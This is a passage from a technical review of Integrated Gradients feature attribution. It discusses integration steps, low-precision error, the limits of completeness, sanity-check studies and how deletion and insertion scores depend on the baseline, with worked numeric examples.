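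A better test is whether the individual attributions change when the number of steps increases. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies this test to an image classifier, dividing the output among pathways through the network. The error in the total was already below 1% of the output difference at the smallest number of steps, but the paper still compared each pathway's contribution and the top-ranked pathways with the results at 512 steps. At 64 steps, the overlap with the top-ranked pathways at 512 steps was above 0.9 for the vast majority of images.

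Another check is to repeat the final analysis with different numbers of steps. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a study of language models, uses only seven. Its main result, a difference in how similar the attributions are, was 0.10 with three steps, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven. The sign of the result seems fairly stable, but its size still fell between four and seven steps, and the comparison doesn't extend beyond seven.

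### Steps and rounding in large language models

Integrated Gradients often needs more steps on language models than Captum's default. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the end-of-text token as the baseline. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the delta changed little after about 500 steps. For Qwen, it varied more and fell more slowly, so the main experiments used 1,000 steps. A delta can stop changing while it is still far from zero, so its size matters too.

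The number of steps can also depend on the baseline. *XU-RS* averages over many baseline prompts. In one of its calculations, 123 baseline prompts used 512 steps each and the other five used 2,048 each, so explaining a single prompt took 73,216 gradients. Aswal and Hudelot used only 12 steps for their much smaller diffusion model and report that the error stayed within their tolerance.

An evenly spaced grid can also miss the part of the path where gradients are largest. Liu and colleagues found very large gradients in Llama 3.2 about 1% of the way along the path, but a right-endpoint sum with 50 steps first samples the gradient at 2%.

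Low-precision arithmetic adds an error that more integration steps can't remove. Many language models run in bf16, a 16-bit number format in which neighboring values differ by up to about 0.8%. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. If a model's score is about 20 at the input and about 19.5 at the baseline, rounding both to bf16 can change the difference of about 0.5 by up to 0.125, or a quarter.

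The error in the gradients can be much larger. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, 2026) compared bf16 gradients with gradients from fp32, the standard 32-bit format, while fine-tuning Gemma-4 models. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The similarity was at least 0.96 in the upper third of the networks. In the lower third, the median fell from about 0.7 for texts of 200 to 350 tokens to 0.48 at about 730 tokens and −0.13 at about 2,260. Qwen3.8-27B had higher values, from 0.67 to 0.93, on long prompts with medical images.

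Lee checked that fp32 was accurate enough to serve as the reference by adding random noise of one part in a million to every layer's output, which hardly changed the gradients. Lee also found that the disagreement came from rounding when the model processes the prompt, before it computes any gradients, so switching only the gradient calculation to fp32 didn't help.

This matters for IG because token embeddings sit below all of these layers, so their gradients pass through the unreliable ones. Lee did not run IG, and some of the errors might average out along the path. But a small delta doesn't rule out such errors, since they can cancel when the attributions are summed. For long prompts, it would be sensible to compute a few attributions entirely in fp32 and see whether the token ranking changes.

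### Completeness is easy to satisfy

A method can satisfy completeness without examining the model's gradients. For example, dividing the output difference equally among the 5,550 readings in the wing study would give a delta of exactly zero for every network, input and baseline. Giving the whole difference to the first reading would also satisfy completeness.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's dummy requirement, that a feature that never affects the output must get zero, rules out equal division. If the product model had a third time step that didn't affect its output, equal division would still give each step 2 of the 6 points, but IG would give the unused step zero. Completeness is only one of several requirements that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need together to single out IG.

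Rescaling can also force scores to add up. Getnet and colleagues give each pair of ECG signals a score Wᵢⱼ, which measures whether the signal that differs more from the baseline also has the larger gradient. They then multiply all the scores by

λ = [F(x) − F(x′)] / Σ Wᵢⱼ

Getnet and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaled scores sum to the output difference only by construction. They also warn that λ is undefined when the original scores sum to zero.

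When the scores sum to nearly zero, a small change in one of them can also reverse the sign of every rescaled score. Suppose the three pairs have scores of 2, −1.5 and −0.4, which sum to 0.1, and the output difference is 0.9. Then λ is 9 and the scores become 18, −13.5 and −3.6. If the second score were −1.7 instead, the sum would be −0.1 and λ would be −9, so all three rescaled scores would change sign but still sum to exactly 0.9.

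For the same reason, a method that lacks completeness isn't necessarily worse. TIMING's scores, for example, don't sum to the output difference, but this alone doesn't show that its ranking is wrong.

### What completeness is useful for

Completeness is useful mainly because it gives attributions the same units as the model's output. If a model predicts temperature, an attribution of 0.3 means that the feature accounts for 0.3 °C of the difference between the model's predictions for the input and the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that completeness gives meaning to both the size and the sign of an attribution. A plain gradient's units depend on the feature, such as degrees per unit of pressure, so gradients for unlike features are hard to compare.

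Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness most valuable when people use the model's output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the most likely class. Completeness also lets users add up the contributions of a group of features. In their chemistry example, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs contributed −3%. Completeness implies that the features of single atoms account for the remaining 57%.

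These units depend on which output the user explains. A classifier's raw score can keep rising after the probability has almost reached 1, so attributions for the score and for the probability can differ even with the same baseline. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* points out that the gradient of a probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

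The delta is also a good check on code, since it can reveal a wrong target class or a part of the network that blocks gradients. But it won't catch an unintended baseline. For example, if someone forgets to supply a baseline, Captum uses zeros and the attributions still add up correctly.

### Questions that complete attributions cannot answer

People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can fail for any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

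Three models with a single feature show the problem. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Each model is linear between the values in the table, and its slope just before 1 continues past 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | Output rises |

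With one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at F(1) − F(0), regardless of F's values between 0 and 1. Models A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways when the feature increases. Models A and C respond identically near the input, yet their attributions are 1 and 0. A user therefore can't tell from the attribution alone whether to raise or lower the feature, or whether a small change would have any effect.

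The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any two ways a model might behave near the input, no test that uses only a feature's attribution can be guaranteed to distinguish them better than random guessing. The proof constructs a model with the chosen behaviour near the input, then changes its behaviour further away to give the feature any desired attribution.

This assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the question is about, which is normally true of zeros or an average. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes the adjusted ones. Reasonably sized ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models do not. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit for rankings of correlated features, and uses "complete" to describe a ranking rather than a sum.

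The theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows that two models with the same attribution can behave differently, but not that training often produces such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average behaviour in a family of simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope more than a quarter of the time, provided that xⁿ averages between ½ and 1 over the baselines.

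Working out the case n = 2 shows that the result depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | How often the attribution and the slope have different signs |
|---|---|
| −0.8 or 0.8, equally likely | 31% |
| 0 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 2% |

The single baseline of 0.8 meets the stated condition, since its square is 0.64, but the signs differ only 2% of the time. The result seems to need a further assumption, such as baselines that average zero. IG does well with a baseline of 0.8 because it measures the change over a short distance, which is close to the slope. But a baseline that close to the input may no longer represent an absence of information.

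The experiments are a better guide to trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well IG and SHAP could predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to such changes. Both methods performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. For IG, a baseline of zeros, which equalled the mean in the tabular data, generally did worse than a baseline of each feature's minimum.

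Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, as expected for questions about small changes. On images they were also little better than guessing, so completeness can't be the only reason for the failures there. IG used only 20 steps, which may have added numerical error, but SHAP doesn't use such steps and did just as badly.

Another reply is that IG was designed to explain a difference from a baseline, not the effect of a small change. This is a fair defence of the method, but not of how people often use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical study that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain trial eligibility rules had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

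For such questions, they recommend changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and the user wants to detect whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by 1%. Their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting this with five random trials. For ten features that may change together, a chance above 90% requires about 20,000 trials. This approach therefore works well for a few sensors or words but requires many more trials for large groups.

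### The same local behaviour, different rankings

Completeness also conflicts with a property that seems reasonable, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) call weak dependence. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and follows a single linear formula within each. Weak dependence requires the explanation to stay the same throughout a region, as the weights of a linear model do. Srinivas and Fleuret prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that, in general, no list of feature scores can satisfy both properties.

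In their example, the model computes x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives these results:

| Input | Gradient there | IG of x₁ | IG of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs follow the same formula, which gives x₁ three times the weight of x₂. IG ranks x₁ first at (4, 4) but x₂ first at (1.5, 1.5), because the path to each input also crosses the region where x₂ has more weight. That region contains two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) and a quarter of the path to (4, 4).

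The proof relies on the fact that a linear formula with D features has D weights and one constant, but an explanation has only D scores. Different formulas must therefore share the same scores, and completeness would require those scores to give the right output for each formula. Exceptions include linear models and networks without constant terms. The conflict also disappears if the baseline lies in the same region as the input. For example, with a baseline of (1.2, 1.2), x₁ gets three times the credit of x₂ at all three inputs. But regions in a large network can be tiny, so such a baseline might hardly differ from the input.

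Srinivas and Fleuret solve this by giving credit to the network's constants as well as its features. Their method needs no baseline and satisfies both properties, but it can give the features no credit. In the earlier saturated network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), all the credit at x = 2 goes to a constant, although x is the only input.

IG's ranking correctly describes how the output got from its baseline value to its current one, so it can change when the baseline does. It is misleading as a guide to which feature the output responds to now. The other ranking answers that question correctly and doesn't depend on the baseline.

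### Large attributions from a flat part of the path

Completeness also constrains only the sum of the attributions from each part of the path. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* split the path at the point where the output had made 90% of its total change. For the classifier Inception-v3, this point was on average 28% of the way from a grey baseline to the photograph. By completeness, the attributions from the remaining 72% of the path must sum to only 10% of the output difference.

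Averaged over 2,500 photographs, those attributions were nevertheless about 2.5 times as large overall as the attributions from the steep part, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. For two other classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the ratio was about 1.7 to 1.8.

This can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. Suppose the steep part gives two features attributions of 0.5 and 0.4, and the flat part gives them −0.9 and 1.0. The totals are −0.4 and 1.4, which add up to 1 as completeness requires. The first feature appears to count against the prediction only because of the flat part, where the output rose by just 0.1.

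The paper recommends plotting the output along the path and comparing the full attributions with those from the steep part alone. In its tests, the attributions from the steep part changed less when the researchers added noise to the photograph, and did better when they removed the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also focuses on the part of the path where the output changes most. It describes one example in which the gradients at a single point, 2% of the way along the path, gave an excellent explanation, but it bases this judgement on how the picture looked.

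Leaving out the flat part also changes which images are compared. The attributions from the steep part, the first 28% of the path, are exactly what IG would give for a photograph faded to 28% of its full difference from grey. The attributions from the flat part are what IG would give for the original photograph with the faded one as the baseline. If the network gives both photographs nearly the same score, the steep part's attributions may well explain why it recognised the object. Those attributions can't show how the network responds to details that become visible only at full strength.

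## What did sanity checks find about Integrated Gradients?

Completeness holds for any network, even one that has learned nothing, so it can't show whether an attribution map reflects what the network learned. The four sanity checks in this section test this by making a change with a known effect and checking whether the attributions respond as they should.

| Test | What the researcher changes | What the attributions should do |
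|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | Replaces the learned weights with random ones | Change |
| Label shuffling | Trains a second network on randomly reassigned labels | Change |
| Input shift | Adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network so that its outputs stay the same | Stay the same |
| Planted shortcut | Adds a feature to the training data that determines the label | Give that feature the most credit |

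If a map barely changes in the first two tests, it probably shows the input or the network's architecture rather than what the network learned. Passing is weaker evidence because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. For example, a program that used a network's weights to seed a random number generator would produce a different useless map for every network.

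### Familiar maps from randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the first two tests. They used the image classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the main version of the weight test, they randomised Inception v3's weights in 17 stages, from the output down to the input, and computed new maps after each stage.

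The plain gradient changed substantially, while guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed. IG fell between the two. In its map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomization. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar to the original when the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions. With the signs included, the rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

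The label test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used networks trained on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training examples right. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The signs of its IG attributions changed, but the shape of the digit was still clear, and the paper warned that an analyst could mistake the map for a legitimate explanation. The visible digit isn't entirely a fault of IG, because the background is nearly the same in every image and even a network that memorises the labels has to use the strokes.

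### How much of the resemblance comes from the baseline?

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of IG, had already replied to an earlier workshop version of this work. *A Note about* traced the resemblance on handwritten digits to the analysis, which ignored the signs of the attributions and included pixels whose attribution is zero because they match the baseline. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, so with a black baseline they get zero attribution from every network, trained or random.

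These shared zeros are enough to produce a high rank correlation. Suppose a share p of the attributions is zero in both maps, and the rest are unrelated positive numbers. In a long list, the rank correlation is then about

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.86 when half the values are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. The same would happen with text. If a 20-word review is padded at the end with 80 filler tokens and the baseline is all filler tokens, any two networks would seem to agree almost perfectly when the comparison ignores signs.

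When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random, then fell no further. To explain the remaining correlation, they multiplied digit images by random numbers instead of gradients. Pairs of these products had an average correlation of 0.424. The remaining correlation therefore comes from the first factor in the IG formula, the difference between input and baseline, which is the same for both networks.

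Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures by comparing IG maps with random images, which gave correlations near zero. Any correlation above zero therefore looked like a failure. Digit images multiplied by random numbers are a fairer comparison because, like IG maps, they include the difference between input and baseline as a factor.

The size of this remainder depends on the baseline. Let d be a feature's distance from its baseline value, and suppose that the average gradients of two unrelated networks are independent draws from a normal distribution. Each absolute attribution is the distance times the size of a gradient, so its logarithm is the sum of a shared part, log d, and a part specific to the network. The correlation between the logarithms is then

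V / (V + π²/8)

where V is the variance of log d over the features, and π²/8 is the variance of the logarithm of the gradient's size. For readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, three common baselines give these values:

| Baseline | Range of distances | Correlation between unrelated networks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 to 1 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0 to 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Farthest end of the range | 0.5 to 1 | 0.03 |

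IG would seem much more sensitive to the weights with the last baseline, although the networks and their gradients are equally random in every row. It may still be a poor baseline, because it can preserve the timing of a signal that it should remove. A zero baseline gives a correlation of 0.5 if the standardised series is normally distributed. A weight test that ignores signs therefore partly measures how much the features' distances from the baseline vary.

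Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested the role of the difference factor by removing it. They randomised an Inception network and compared its maps with the original ones using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. Removing the factor almost halved this similarity. They recommend that users look at both versions. Without the factor, the scores are average gradients, which no longer sum to the difference in output.

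The original comparison also missed a difference in the sum of the attributions, because Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 before comparing them. Sundararajan and Taly found that this sum approached zero as they randomised the digit network, because the score for the original class dropped. After rescaling, a map whose attributions sum to almost zero can look as strong as a map for a confident prediction.

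### What survives the criticism of the tests

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a low similarity is not always good, because pure noise can get an almost perfect score on the test. Structural similarity depends on how two maps vary together, and independent noise doesn't vary with anything. Gradients in deep ReLU networks often resemble noise, so the test gives better scores to methods that rely on them. IG benefits less than the plain gradient because averaging along the path removes some of the noise.

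They also argue that a correct explanation should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't either, so the grass should get little credit both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of signals, and every signal in the first group is at least ten times as strong as any in the second. With random weights, the chance that the first group's contribution is positive but no larger than the second's is at most about 3%.

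Randomising a layer barely changes the output of some networks. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a residual network, which has connections that skip over layers, and the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones. An explanation that changed completely would then be wrong. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but not which of two passing methods is better.

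The task used in a sanity check can also affect the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a digit image contains nothing but the digit, so a trained and a random network may both respond to it. Similar maps are then not evidence against the method. In one of the tasks they built to rule this out, each image showed a photograph from one group of five classes next to a photograph from another group, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the relevant photograph, while the random network's maps covered both.

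On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. Yona and Greenfeld's study weakens the case against methods that fail on ordinary images, but they did not test IG, so it doesn't show how IG would do on the new tasks. The concern about ordinary images also applies to a time series that is flat except for one burst of activity, because almost any network would respond to the burst.

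Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. One version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other version compares no maps with each other. It measures how much the complexity of a map rises when the whole network becomes random:

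(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the map of the trained network, ê is the map of the random one, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions. Entropy is highest when the values are spread evenly over the bins.

All ten methods tested, including IG, passed the yes-or-no test because they responded to randomisation. But they all scored poorly in absolute terms, and their ranking changed considerably between the original test and the entropy version. The repaired tests were usually more reliable than the original, but the three versions still scored only between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 means complete reliability.

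The entropy version doesn't remove the influence of the baseline either. None of the maps became as complex as random attributions. On handwritten digits, IG with a black baseline could not produce a map that complex for any network, because about 80% of the attributions stay at zero. With 100 bins, such a map has an entropy of at most 1.42, compared with 4.61 for values spread evenly over all the bins.

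The choice of similarity measure can make a sanity check misleading. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a more recent image study, fully randomised a medical image classifier and used cosine similarity to compare the maps from before and after. IG changed the most of the methods compared, with a similarity of 0.628. The model's built-in explanation scored 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the overlap among its top 10% of patches was 0.109, about the level expected by chance. Cosine similarity tends to be high for maps without negative values, even when they are unrelated. Two unrelated lists of absolute values from a normal distribution have a similarity of about 0.64, so IG's score of 0.628 may not indicate any remaining resemblance.

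The original finding now holds only as a warning about how attributions are displayed. IG's attributions do depend on the network's weights, most clearly in their signs, but a display that ignores signs can show the input's outline even when the network has learned nothing.

### Shifting every input by a constant

The input-shift test is the only one of the four that was designed with the choice of baseline in view. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0. The two networks have identical weights, except that the second has different constants in its first layer:

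b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

Here w are the weights of a unit, b₁ and b₂ are its constants in the two networks, and m is the shift, which is −1 for every pixel. The change in the constants cancels the shift, so both networks have the same output and gradients for every image.

With a black image as the baseline (the lowest pixel value in the data), IG produced identical maps for the two networks. With a baseline of zeros, the maps differed, because zero is black for the first network and white for the second. For the second network, fully white strokes match the baseline and get no attribution, so any attribution goes to the darker pixels around them.

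The researchers then used a checkerboard shift, which varied from pixel to pixel. The black baseline now failed too, because a uniform image no longer corresponded to black for the second network, and the checkerboard appeared in the attributions. They also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

As with the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, these failures would disappear if the user converted the baseline along with the input. The test therefore examines the rule for choosing a baseline rather than the IG formula. Kindermans and colleagues tried two rules, but the formula shows how others would do:

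| Rule for the baseline | Same shift for every feature | Different shift for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Fails | Fails |
| Lowest value in the data | Passes | Fails |
| Moving average of the input | Passes | Usually fails |
| Each feature's training mean | Passes | Passes |
| Recordings from the training data | Passes | Passes |

The moving average usually fails in the last column because it also smooths the pattern of the shift, so the difference between the pattern and its smoothed copy ends up in the attributions. Sensor data often has a different shift for each feature. If every thermometer in a building has its own calibration error and the network has learned to compensate, a zero baseline would assign attribution to the errors, but using the training means as the baseline would remove them.

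If the same vector were added to every text embedding and the next layer subtracted it, the model's output would stay the same, but attributions computed with a zero-vector baseline would change. Attributions computed with the mask token, the padding token or the average embedding would not, because these baselines shift along with the other embeddings. Passing this test is therefore little help in choosing among the three, since padding and mask tokens gave very different results in Enguehard's experiments.

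Forgetting to adjust the baseline after changing the data is an ordinary mistake, although the checkerboard example from Kindermans and colleagues is contrived. Anyone who changes how a pipeline scales its data and leaves the baseline at zero has changed what the input is compared with. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might not notice a similar distortion in audio or text.

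Of the six image studies from 2017 to 2024 described here that ran IG, only this one compared baselines. The other five each tested IG with a single baseline, usually black or zero, so their results apply to IG with that baseline. A map that keeps the outline of a bright object on a black background might keep a different outline, or hardly any, with another baseline.

### Do the results carry over to text?

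Kokhlikyan and colleagues also trained BERT to judge the sentiment of film reviews and randomised its weights layer by layer, with ten random trials per layer. The median cosine similarity between the original and new attributions was close to zero, with or without the difference factor. Training on shuffled labels also changed the attributions. They conclude that IG is more sensitive to a model's weights on text than on images.

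Their explanation is that each token's score is a sum over its embedding's dimensions, so the contributions of the difference factor largely cancel. The formula above supports this. With random gradients, the size of a token's score is typically proportional to its embedding's distance from the baseline. If those distances vary by only about 10% between tokens, the correlation between the absolute scores of unrelated networks is about 0.01. The correlation would be much higher if some tokens were close to the baseline and others far from it, so the result could depend on the baseline. The paper doesn't specify which baseline it used for its text experiments.

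The contrast with images is also less clear because the researchers used structural similarity for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation for both, the correlation for image maps also dropped to about zero after they randomised the last layer. Randomised networks can also have rougher gradients that require more integration steps, as the researchers observed with Inception, so some of the change in a map could be numerical error. The convergence delta might reveal this error.

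A related test compares two working networks. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) found that functionally equivalent text classifiers can produce different rankings of the same words. This is worrying for anyone who wants to learn about language from one network's attributions. But it doesn't show that the attributions are wrong, because two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. If "brilliant" and "masterpiece" always occur together in the training reviews, one network may rely on "brilliant" and the other on "masterpiece".

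With IG, the baseline can add to the disagreement. Suppose that both features are at least 1 in all real data. Model A computes x₁ + x₂. Model B computes the same sum plus ReLU(1 − x₂) − ReLU(1 − x₁). The extra terms are zero whenever both features are at least 1, so the two models agree on every real input. At the input (2, 2), IG gives these attributions:

| Model | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
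|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| B | 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The baseline (0, 0) lies outside the data, and half of the path crosses a region where the models differ but neither learned from real examples. With the baseline (1, 1), the whole path stays inside the data and the disagreement disappears. Comparing several training runs under both an unrealistic and a realistic baseline would show how much of the disagreement between real classifiers arises this way.

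The paper also counts it as a failure that attributions for an untrained network predicted its behaviour better than random attributions did. This is harder to accept, because an untrained network still computes something from its input, and a good explanation of that computation should do better than a random one. It matters more whether the attributions for the trained and untrained networks differ.

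*More Than Words* (2021) applied both comparisons, between two training runs and between a trained and an untrained network, to scores for words and for whole sentences. With SHAP, sentence scores usually did better than word scores on both tests. With IG, sentence scores agreed better between training runs but were worse at distinguishing trained from untrained networks. More stable scores are therefore not necessarily more sensitive to what the network has learned. For example, scores based mostly on sentence length would be stable regardless of what the network had learned.

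### Randomisation tests on time series and weather

In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) included weight randomisation and label shuffling in a benchmark of attribution methods for time series. They trained a convolutional network on each of six datasets, including heartbeats, engine noise and gestures, and computed attributions for 100 test samples from each. They standardised the data and used a sequence of zeros as the only baseline for IG.

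As with the digits, part of any agreement between trained and random networks then comes from multiplying by the difference between input and baseline, and keeping the signs of the attributions would remove much of that agreement.

The tests are also informative only if the network has learned something. On one of the six datasets, which has two classes, the trained network's F1 score was only 0.60 on the full test set, compared with at least 0.92 on the others. If a network does little better than guessing, its attributions may resemble those of a random network because neither has learned much, so a failed test on that dataset would provide little evidence about the attribution method.

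*GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses a comparison that helps separate these causes. It explains networks that forecast weather on a graph of locations, and randomises the weights with five seeds. It then compares the trained network's map with the random networks' maps, and the random networks' maps with each other. If the maps mostly reflected the input and the architecture, the trained network's map should resemble the random ones about as much as they resemble each other.

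In a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the trained network's IG map was always less similar to the maps from networks with random weights than those maps were to each other. This held for 50 randomly chosen forecast targets and for the 50 with the largest errors. This comparison is better evidence than a single low correlation, because the similarity among the random-weight maps shows how much agreement the input and architecture produce alone. Multiplying the gradient by the input also did well, so the test doesn't favour IG over that simpler method.

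*GeoXplain* (2026) also runs a weight-randomisation test with five seeds, on three forecasts by a weather model that reads two time steps. It separately checks completeness for IG, but only for the sum over both time steps, not for how IG divides the credit between them.

### Planting a known shortcut

The first three tests show whether attributions change when they should, but not whether they identify the right features. Researchers can check that only when they know at least some of what the network relies on. They can arrange this by planting a shortcut, such as a rare word added to every positive review in the training data. If the network learns to rely on that word, a good method should rank it first.

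*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) develops this into a protocol for text classifiers. It criticises earlier work for lacking strong guarantees that the planted word was the network's most important clue. Without one, a low rank for the word could mean either that the method failed or that the network relied on other evidence. The paper concludes that how well attribution methods perform depends on the task, and that a method that finds a single planted word may not find more complex shortcuts.

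The baseline can also change whether IG passes a sanity check. If a shortcut consists of two words that affect the output only when both are present, it behaves like the earlier model that multiplies two time steps. IG splits the credit equally when the baseline contains neither word, but gives all of it to the second word when the baseline already contains the first. If the test expects both words to rank highest, IG would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

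In a time series, the type of shortcut can determine which baseline seems best. A planted spike is far from zero, so a zero baseline gives IG a good chance of finding it. A planted fault that holds a standardised sensor at its average value of zero gets no attribution, because it matches that baseline. A normal recording can work better as the baseline for this fault. For example, if a network detects the fault at two time steps by computing −(x₁² + x₂²), a normal recording of (1, −1) gives each faulty reading an attribution of 1.

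A zero baseline could therefore look reliable on a benchmark with only planted spikes and useless on one with only planted flat lines. Serramazza and colleagues found a difference of this kind on artificial data, though with feature ablation instead of IG. IG did poorly on the patterns that Zhang and colleagues planted, and rerunning their test with several baselines would show how much of that result is due to the baseline rather than IG itself.

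## Can a faithfulness score pick the right baseline?

Faithfulness scores seem to offer a way to choose a baseline by experiment, and the most common ones are deletion and insertion. Deletion ranks the features by attribution, removes them in steps, highest-ranked first, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve of outputs is good. Insertion starts from an input with every feature removed and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly and a large area is good. Neither score requires knowing the correct explanation.

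But a network needs a value for every input, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. Sarpong and Commey point out that both curves depend on this replacement, just as IG depends on its baseline. Using the test to choose a baseline for IG therefore requires choosing a baseline for the test as well.

### Each baseline wins its own test

Suppose a model computes x₁ + 2x₂, the input is (10, 3) and the training means are 8 and 1. The output is 16. With a zero baseline, IG attributes 10 to x₁ and 6 to x₂, so x₁ ranks first. With the mean baseline, it attributes 2 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, so x₂ ranks first. The table shows the output before removal, after removing one feature and after removing both.

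| Ranking | Features replaced with zeros | Features replaced with means |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first (zero baseline) | 16, 6, 0 | 16, 14, 10 |
| x₂ first (mean baseline) | 16, 10, 0 | 16, 12, 10 |

When zeros replace the removed features, the zero baseline gets the better deletion score, because the output falls to 6 after one step, compared with 10 for the mean baseline. When means replace them, the mean baseline scores better, with 12 against 14. Insertion scores favor the same baseline in each case.

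For any linear model, no baseline can score better on a deletion test than the values the test substitutes for removed features. Replacing feature i with the value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. IG gives the feature this same attribution when r is the baseline, so ranking features by attribution removes those with the largest drops first. This order makes the output as low as possible after each removal.

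*Back to the Baseline* proves that IG with a zero baseline is among the best methods if the test replaces removed features with zeros. It also proves that the plain gradient is best if the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. Adding this noise raises a feature by ½ on average, whatever its value, so only the weights matter. If the noise replaced the value instead, IG with a baseline of ½ would give the best ranking.

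Deep networks aren't linear, so a baseline that matches the replacement doesn't always score best, but it still has an advantage worth checking for. Kavak and Wachinger replace pixels with the average colour of the training images for all their removal scores. On their scale from −1 to 1, the usual ImageNet average is −0.03 for red, −0.09 for green and −0.19 for blue. Their noise baseline averages 0, while black is −1, so part of the noise baseline's large lead on deletion may come from being closer to the replacement colour.

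Some of the researchers' other scores don't involve replacing pixels, and noise did better on those too. The highest-scoring pixel fell on the object 81% of the time with one noise baseline and 71% with black. The noise maps also changed more when the researchers computed them for a different class, as they should. However, a map can highlight the object without explaining the prediction. Guided Grad-CAM, which produces sharp outlines, had its highest-scoring pixel on the object 91% of the time, although its scores had almost no correlation with changes in the output.

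### Eleven replacements for the same pixels

*Back to the Baseline* measured how much the replacement matters for real image classifiers. It used eleven replacements: five plain colours, two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling pixels and two ways of scrambling the image's frequencies. For a ResNet-50, the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score changed greatly with the replacement. Someone could often make a particular method win by choosing a suitable replacement.

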